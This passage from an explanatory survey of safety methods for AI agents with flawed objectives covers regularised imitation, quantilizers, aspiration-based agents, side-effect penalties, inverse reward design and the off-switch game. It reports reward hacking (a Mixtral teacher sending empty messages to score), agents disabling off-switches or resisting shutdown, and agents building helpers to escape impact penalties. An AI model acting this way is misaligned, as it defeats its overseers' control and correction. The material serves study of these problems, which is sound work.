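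When $E$ happens, the predictor gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ or more, even if no person has ever behaved that way. An agent can then switch to that behaviour permanently with a total divergence of about $\Delta$ bits. If the clause took 100 bits, the divergence would be about 69 in the natural units used above. Over a lifetime of a million actions this averages 0.00007 per action, so a developer who watched only the average would barely notice the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of the total.

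More data hardly helps, because the agent only needs some event that is easy to describe and has never happened before. The proof shows that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

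The result matters only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be for an agent that could get it by taking over its reward channel. It also concerns a predictor that no computer can run. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, with Mixtral itself playing the student. Each student reply earned the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive it sounded. A conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's total divergence from ordinary Mixtral was capped at 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

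With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were also empty, and each counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Silent exchanges use few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence added almost none, because a model gives another empty turn a high probability after several in a row. With a budget of 10, the teacher produced these silent exchanges only part of the time.

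GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching better than the budget-10 agent's in 85% of cases, and better than the budget-20 agent's in 89%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour differed much more from that of real teachers than from that of the model of them.

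The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer a base model into a simple pattern for a small one-off penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem requires. They also did only a handful of training runs, and the harm was limited to a teacher being rude.

Quantilizers and best-of-$n$ sampling share a weakness, because the factor by which they can increase risk applies to the model's risk instead of that of the people it imitates. If people would never do something but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might do it as often as one time in 100.

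Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Suppose that under one hypothesis the driver turns left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while under another the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.1, and asks the driver for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is no more likely than the real person to take any given action, so it never does something the person would never do. A quantilizer based on this imitator would then multiply the person's own risk.

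The requests for help become rare over time, though they may never stop. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

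### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to a single decision. Suppose a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes 10,000 separate decisions, each with a one in ten thousand risk of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with 1% for people making the same decisions.

The risk is greater when a disaster needs several steps. Suppose it happens only after three particular actions in a row, and people take each with probability one in 100, so they cause the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that treats each step as a new decision can take each of these actions every time, which makes the disaster certain. It can raise the probability by a factor of 100 at each step, and so by a factor of a million over three steps. For a language model that quantilized every token with $q = 0.5$, the factor would be $2^{100}$ after 100 tokens.

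The quantilizer regains this protection if it ranks complete plans and samples one from the top fraction, because the factor then applies only once. But the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they must cover, so the method soon becomes impractical. Best-of-$n$ sampling on whole answers avoids this problem for a single conversation, but not for an agent that works for months.

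### What the base distribution has to be like

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their risk. Estimating the risk of rare disasters is hard because it takes so many observations. To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in a million decisions, the firm would need to observe about three million decisions without one.

A quantilizer can also do badly when ordinary actions have a low average loss. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of a firm's ordinary decisions gain it £1,000 and the other half lose it £1,000, in ways the objective ignores, so the firm breaks even on average. If the objective happens to rank the losing half higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ chooses only from that half and loses £1,000 every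 time. The bound still holds because it covers only the losses, not the gains that offset them.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee survives. The true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part that the objective leaves out. Let $k$ be the largest average loss that the hidden part causes among human demonstrations, and let $c$ be the most that the hidden part can ever add. A quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected score minus

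$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

In the firm's case, $k = 0$, $c = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.5$, which gives the loss of £1,000. If the objective never underrates an action, $c$ is zero and only the first term remains. If the hidden part can add any amount but subtract only a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximisation. If it can add or subtract any amount, only imitation has any guarantee. A firm therefore needs some idea of how its objective is wrong before it chooses a quantilizer.

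The cap also restricts good actions. If a researcher has one chance in a billion of hitting on a certain cure, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most one chance in ten million. To make the cure likely, its user would have to set $q$ near one in a billion, and the bound would then no longer limit the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster. Arbital describes the same problem for any good long-run outcome that is currently very improbable. A quantilizer is better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well, where an answer from the top 1% would be a real improvement.

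### How hard to push

Maier and colleagues called for a limit on optimisation but gave no figure, whereas $q$ is at least a number that someone can set. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

For language models, the 2026 result of Aouad and colleagues on reward optimisation suggests a point at which to stop lowering $q$. In the earlier example, 300,000 comparisons supported a divergence of about 6.4, and going further didn't raise their ceiling on the possible gain. A quantilizer reaches that divergence at a $q$ of about 1/600, so a smaller $q$ would raise the bound on harm without raising the ceiling on the benefit. This depends on their assumptions, including normally distributed rewards, but it ties the choice of $q$ to how much the developers know about people's preferences.

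Experiments with quantilizers are small and mostly old. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid with up to four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one faulty tile that reported a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Ordinary learning agents could not overcome the faulty reward, while quantilizing helped. With four good tiles, an agent that settles on the tile with the highest reported reward gets a true reward of 0, while one that picks at random among all five gets 0.72 on average.

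Carey tested quantilizers on three games with human demonstrations and deliberately poor objectives. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations, and they beat the maximiser at the real task in all three games. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was also substantially better at hopping than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but in the other two games quantilizers were somewhat worse than this kind of imitation. Those two included a pinball game, the only one of the three for which the theory offered a guarantee.

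### Aiming at a target

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents without that preference. In *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, project members describe agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, called an aspiration. A satisficer with a threshold of three apples is free to bring home as many as it can, whereas an agent that aims for an average of exactly three is not.

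Their example is a shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys three apples or six. Consider two plans:

- The low lottery is to take the bus and buy three apples. The agent gets three with probability 2/3 and otherwise none, so it expects 2.
- The high lottery is to walk and buy six, which always gives 6.

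To average 3, the agent chooses the high lottery with probability

$$p = \frac{\text{target} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}} = \frac{3 - 2}{6 - 2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

and the low one otherwise, since $\tfrac14 \times 6 + \tfrac34 \times 2 = 3$. The same formula works for any target between the lowest and highest expected values the agent can achieve, and no method can reach a target outside that range.

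The guarantee covers only the average. In SatisfIA's example, an agent told to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could toss a suitably weighted coin and cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. So the project's algorithm looks for moderate actions and adjusts the target as it goes. Suppose the agent takes the bus with a target of 3 apples. By bus it can expect anything from 2 to 4, and 3 is halfway. If it reaches the market, where it can get from 3 to 6, it moves its target to the halfway point there, 4.5, and tosses a fair coin to choose between 3 apples and 6. If it misses the market, it gets none. The average is $\tfrac23 \times 4.5 = 3$, which matches the target. The project proved that the algorithm always meets a feasible target on average when the agent's model of the world is correct.

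Many other plans also average 3, including the sensible plan of walking to the market and buying three. Usually only one plan, or a few equivalent ones, maximises a quantity, but a large set of plans meets a target. SatisfIA aims to use this freedom to choose plans that are safer by some general measure, such as how much they change the world.

Its first attempts show how difficult this is. The agent has a week to collect 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under one rule, the agent keeps its target near the middle of what is still possible. This was meant to leave room for moderation, but the agent harvests the maximum on each of the first two days. Another rule favours small daily amounts, so the agent does nothing for four days and has to harvest the maximum on the last two. Both rules look only one step ahead, and the project has since turned to measures that look further.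 The project also warns against minimising any combined measure of danger as far as possible, because that measure would be another imperfect objective, and prefers to keep some randomness in the choice.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, corrected 2025) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. With one quantity, the agent needs a plan on each side of the target, and with two it needs three plans whose expected results form a triangle around the target. Suppose the courier's firm wants an average of 40 deliveries a day on 15 litres of fuel. Staying in the depot gives 0 deliveries and 0 litres, a short round gives 40 and 10, and a long round gives 60 and 30. The agent meets both targets on average if it chooses these plans with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Dima and colleagues use the same geometry,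 with more corners for more quantities, to keep the targets feasible as the agent acts.

These guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world and a separate, hand-written decision rule. SatisfIA deliberately rules out a single trained network that does everything, which is how most language-model agents work. The closest existing design it identifies is the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts which action will lead to a total the user asks for. That network learns its behaviour, so it doesn't have the same proof.

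An agent with a target could also hand the work to a system that maximises, and preventing this is outside the project's present scope. A target does not correct a flawed objective either. If the firm asks for an average of 35 minutes per round, the agent can meet the target exactly by mixing slow routes with routes past the school.

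## Penalties for side effects: attainable utility preservation

An agent can meet its target exactly and still do harm that the target doesn't cover. Since nobody can list everything that matters, some researchers have proposed penalising an agent for any large change it makes to the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that this approach assumes people have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a big change that nobody asked for is probably bad.

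Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this example. At every step they subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the robot's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the robot loses 2 points for the extra time it takes to go round the vase, and breaking the vase brings a penalty of 5, it goes round. A robot whose task is to make an omelette will still break eggs, as long as the reward for the omelette is greater than the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would stop the robot from making the omelette.

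### Choosing the baseline

Using the room's starting state as the baseline is the obvious choice, but it gives the robot a reason to stop other people from changing the room. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with two of the penalties tested took it off the belt.

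A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another example, the vase is on the belt and will fall off the end and break, and the robot gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after the rescue the robot receives a penalty at every step because the vase is intact. The robot can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, a behaviour researchers call offsetting.

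The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to put it back. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. The remedy is to compare the futures that would follow from the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. These futures are called inaction rollouts.

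### Relative reachability

The penalty also needs a measure of how far the current state is from the baseline. If the measure only checks whether the agent can still return to the baseline, any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty. If a robot had to break one vase, the penalty would then give it no reason to avoid breaking a hundred others.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, averages the loss over all $N$ possible states. If the agent is in state $x$ and the baseline state is $b$, the distance is

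$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\{0,\ R(b, s) - R(x, s)\}$$

$R(x, s)$ is how easily the agent can reach state $s$ from state $x$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. In one test, the agent had to move a box out of its way and could push it either to the side or into a corner, where it would be stuck. Both moves were irreversible in a strict sense, so the simpler measure penalised them equally, and the agent took the shorter path, which put the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalised pushing the box into the corner more, because that made every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

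### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies some auxiliary objectives, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

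$R$ is the reward for the task and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary objective $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that objective from then on. The agent never pursues these auxiliary objectives. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to measure them.

Suppose the robot is standing in front of the vase, with two auxiliary objectives that have nothing to do with crossing the room:

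| Auxiliary objective | Do nothing | Step forward, through the vase | Step sideways, round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase upright | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Be near the door | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Stepping forward changes the two values by 10 and 1, a total of 11. Dividing by 20 gives 0.55. Stepping sideways changes them by 0 and 1, which gives 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the paper, the penalties are about 0.37 and 0.03. Even if the detour takes three such sideways steps, the total penalty is only 0.10.

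With only the second objective, the two actions would receive the same penalty. The method therefore depends on the auxiliary objectives being sensitive to whatever the designers forgot. Turner and colleagues argue that they probably are, because the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others. Broken factory equipment, for example, hampers every objective that requires it. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many objectives, it probably preserves its ability to pursue the correct one, and the designers can fix their mistake later.

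Penalising increases in the agent's abilities, as well as decreases, discourages it from resisting shutdown. If people will switch the agent off unless it stops them, stopping them would raise its ability to pursue almost any objective, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it. Penalising increases also discourages the agent from collecting resources, which the power-seeking theorems suggest would help with most objectives. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also makes desirable changes harder.

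### Tests in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. The agent earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2 on a hidden performance score if it caused a particular side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The 30 auxiliary objectives were random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

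| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

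The version of relative reachability in this test penalised only decreases and used the never-acted baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their design choices. Similarly, in Krakovna and colleagues' own grids, both measures avoided the sushi, vase and box failures when they used the stepwise baseline.

An AUP agent without a model of the grid failed the off-switch test. It compared only one step of action with one step of inaction, after which it could still disable the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch was therefore at most 1, whereas comparing with being switched off would have given about 250.

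Five random objectives were enough in the crate test. This supports the idea that abilities are linked, but the setting makes it easy because a random objective on a small grid gives a value to every state, including every position of the crate. Making a position unreachable is therefore likely to change how well any such objective can be achieved.

Krakovna and colleagues also chose the penalty weight using information that a real designer would lack. They tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. This shows that a good weight exists, but a designer who could calculate that score wouldn't need the penalty.

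### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and small disturbances can spread chaotically. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP would need more research to work in such large, changing worlds.

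Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli scaled AUP up to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife has billions of states, so they could not give each one a random value. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary objective. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this objective, then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

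The tasks rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red cells, regardless of what happened to the fragile green patterns nearby. To measure side effects, the team compared where the green cells ended up with where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects |
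|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task, where the world changed by itself, this agent usually wandered and earned no reward.

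These were strong results for 2020, since nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. But the team evaluated agents on the same eight or so grids they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise with more grids. The 28% was also not matched in a separate set of runs on the same task, where the default settings cut side effects only to just over half of the unpenalised agent's. In theory, more auxiliary objectives should give more protection, but one worked well and four or eight did worse, which Turner and colleagues could not explain.

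### When undoing is right

The stepwise baseline removes the reason to put the vase back on the belt, but sometimes an agent should undo what it did. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. A version that penalises every change could penalise the robot again for closing the door, since that would save a vase that would break if the robot did nothing.

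Opening the door is only a means to the task, whereas rescuing the vase is its purpose, and neither baseline contains this information. Krakovna and other colleagues later proposed allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by putting the rescued vase back.

Lindner and colleagues gave three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks have no final state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

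### Harm in many small steps

The stepwise baseline has another weakness, because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every box it carries across the room and loses 0.1 points for the scratches it leaves on each trip. Every trip raises its score, so it keeps going. After 1,000 trips it has earned 1,000 points, lost 100 and ruined the floor.

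If the penalty compared the floor with one the robot had never crossed, it would count all the scratches together, but the robot would lose points for every old scratch on every later turn. With 1,000 turns ahead, an early trip would earn the robot 1 point and lose it about 100. The robot would do nothing until the last nine turns, and it would have a reason to undo its work afterwards.

Relative reachability can penalise later harm less than earlier harm. In a room with ten vases, for example, the states are all the combinations of broken and intact vases. Breaking the first vase makes half of the states unreachable, so with the stepwise baseline the penalty is 0.5. The penalty for the second is 0.25, and for the tenth it is about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance and learning the weights from human feedback. This might correct the problem, but it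 would bring back some of the work of finding out what people value.

### Penalties avoided by building a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a capable agent might avoid the penalty by building another agent. Stuart Armstrong worked through many cases in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In one, a robot's only auxiliary objective is to reach a red button, and its task is to get a robot onto a blue button. The robot builds a helper from nearby parts and programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the task.

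While the robot builds the helper, it can still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its penalty is zero. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing forever. Under the stepwise baseline its penalty is still zero, because its action is the same as the baseline action. No penalty applies to the helper.

The never-acted baseline restrains the helper somewhat. But in another of Armstrong's grids, the penalty forces the robot to stay at least eight squares from the red button, so it has to take a long corridor to the blue one. A helper can take the short corridor past the red button, because the formula only measures how quickly the robot could reach the red button. *Subagents and impact measures* concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. In the extreme case, the robot's measured ability hardly changes when it shuts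 itself inside a powerful helper that has promised to obey certain orders, which the robot will never give.

Counting the helper's abilities as well might fix this, but it would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that a rolling boulder could serve as the helper in his grid, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could have chosen to do. The underlying problem is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions.

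These are constructed examples, and nobody appears to have trained an agent that found the trick by itself. The agents in SafeLife had no way to program another machine. For a software agent, though, a helper could be as simple as a script it leaves running. The helper is worth building even if it only reduces the penalty.

### Choosing the weight

Even without such tricks, the penalty has to be the right size. If the vase robot discounts its reward by 0.4% per step, the two steps it saves by breaking the vase are worth about 0.008. The extra penalty for breaking the vase is $0.40\lambda$, so the robot goes round it if $\lambda$ is above 0.02. In the gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and left it unable to pursue any auxiliary objective. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and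 raising it further made the agent stop moving.

Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. Their grids had such a range of weights, but Lindner and colleagues doubt that every environment does. Where small actions have chaotic effects, merely moving around may change the weather, so a high weight stops the agent from acting and a low one lets real harm through. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences of each action has more to pay for. (The claim that simple constraints are enough to deter harmful plans likewise assumes that a penalty can separate them from harmless ones.)

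Doing nothing may not be safe either. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, it will always crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if side effects are measured against doing nothing, the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to work out the equivalent for each task.

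### Language-model agents

Most recent work on language-model agents tests for side effects without using an impact penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have studied side effects mostly when evaluating agents, for example by replacing real tools with a language model that imitates them. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when asked about a dangerous command, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, agents often recognise the danger but may still run the command during a task. They added a separate checker that judges each proposed action from a more abstract description of what the agent is doing, which cut risky actions by 55.3%. The checker needs no baseline because it relies on a model's idea of what is risky, but it may miss a harm that the model doesn't recognise.

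Overman and Bayati (2026) present the closest descendant of AUP in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three limits of the original method: the designer has to calculate the best attainable value for every auxiliary objective, has no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and gets no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version replaces the attainable values with scores from a set of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent's penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for a safe baseline action.

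The weight adjusts itself after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

$\ell_t$ is the harm observed at that step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as more than one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed $\alpha$ if the baseline action is harmless, a large enough penalty always makes the agent choose it, and the user observes the harm.

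They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

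| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.10$ | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.15$ | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest setting, the penalty cut violations by about two-fifths without measurably reducing reward. In a second test, weaker overseers also restrained a coding agent instructed to insert security flaws.

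This largely solves the problem of choosing the weight, at least where violations are frequent and detectable. But it gives up much of the original idea. The five overseers specialised in harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, so the designers had once again listed what matters. Another copy of Sonnet counted the violations, and both the baseline and the weight depended on its counts. In these games the weight started at zero and rose only after violations, so it gave no protection against a catastrophic first violation. Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

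## Treating the stated objective as evidence: inverse reward design and the off-switch game

A robot with an impact penalty still treats its task reward as correct and is only penalised for changing other things. Designers could instead build a machine that treats the written objective as evidence of what they want and stays uncertain about whatever that evidence leaves open. This uncertainty can give the machine a reason to be careful or to let people correct it. Human values may be too complex to write down in full, but this approach doesn't require people to do so, provided the machine draws the right conclusions from what they do write.

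### Working back from the reward to the designer

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. The reward works well on a training map with those two terrains, but then the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about.

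Alice kept her reward because it produced good behaviour on the training map. Any other reward that would have produced the same behaviour there could equally well be what she wants. Similarly, when someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually infer that not all of them are, since otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

Let $w$ be a list of what each square of each terrain is really worth to Alice, and $\tilde w$ the list she wrote. Let $\tilde\phi$ count the squares of each terrain that the robot crosses, on average, when it follows $\tilde w$ on the training map. The probability that $w$ is what she wants is then

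$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees Alice's reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Without $Z(w)$, a $w$ that gave every route a million extra points would seem to explain her choice very well.

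Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over ten squares of dirt and the other over six of grass. Alice's reward subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt. She may really dislike grass that much, in which case the dirt route is 8 points better, or she may mind it no more than dirt, in which case the dirt route is 4 points worse. If $\beta = 0.5$ and her only alternative was a reward that sent the robot over the grass, she would have written this one with probability 98% in the first case and 12% in the second. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the robot should be 89% sure that she dislikes grass that much.

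It learns nothing about lava. No route on the training map includes a lava square, so changing the value of lava in $w$ changes neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. If values of −10, 0 and +10 per lava square were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely afterwards.

Now suppose a new map has a direct route across four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour across ten squares of dirt.

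| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +10 | 16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally gives lava a reward of 0 and drives through it. So does a robot that maximises its average reward over the three possibilities, because averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it goes round the lava because it can't rule out that lava is terrible.

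The worst case depends on which reference point is assigned zero reward. If the reference point is one of the robot's options, the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every possible reward. The team tried several reference points, and the average behaviour on the training map worked best, probably because the training and test maps were so similar.

### What the experiments showed

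In simulated maps with about 5% lava, this method reliably kept the robot off the lava as long as it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also handled a kind of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test map some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor's readings Alice meant to reward, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

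A harder version had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The robot still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

These tests had no human designers. The method also avoids good surprises as much as bad ones, so the robot would go round an unexpected pot of gold. It can't find a true reward that its prior excludes. The experiments allowed only rewards that add up weighted features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were only the colours of the squares, probably no such sum would match what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to sums, but still needs a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it.

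Inverse reward design handles situations that never came up in testing much better than ones that came up but went unnoticed. The courier's firm would get some protection if it had tested its objective during the school holidays. A penalty for driving past children would not have changed any of the routes then, so in September the van would still allow for the possibility that the firm wanted one. But if the firm tested in term time, failed to notice the van in the lane and kept the objective, the method would count that as evidence that the firm didn't mind.

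A designer can narrow the gaps by testing in more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which only has to work there. The method then combines these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. A single map with lava would be enough for the robot to learn about lava.

### The off-switch game

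Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to handling wrong objectives. One of the simplest questions a machine can ask is whether it should go ahead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine whose goal is to serve a person has a reason to ask this.

The machine is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human by disabling its off switch or by other means. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

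Suppose it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. If the machine waits, an informed human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. In general, with a perfectly rational human, waiting beats the machine's next best option by

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

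where $U$ is the value of the action. The first term is the benefit the machine would forgo by switching itself off (6 here) and the second is the harm it would risk by acting (8 here). Neither can be negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts a sensible decision-maker.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that the action is good. The last column shows how often the human can make the wrong choice, in either direction, before waiting stops being the best option.

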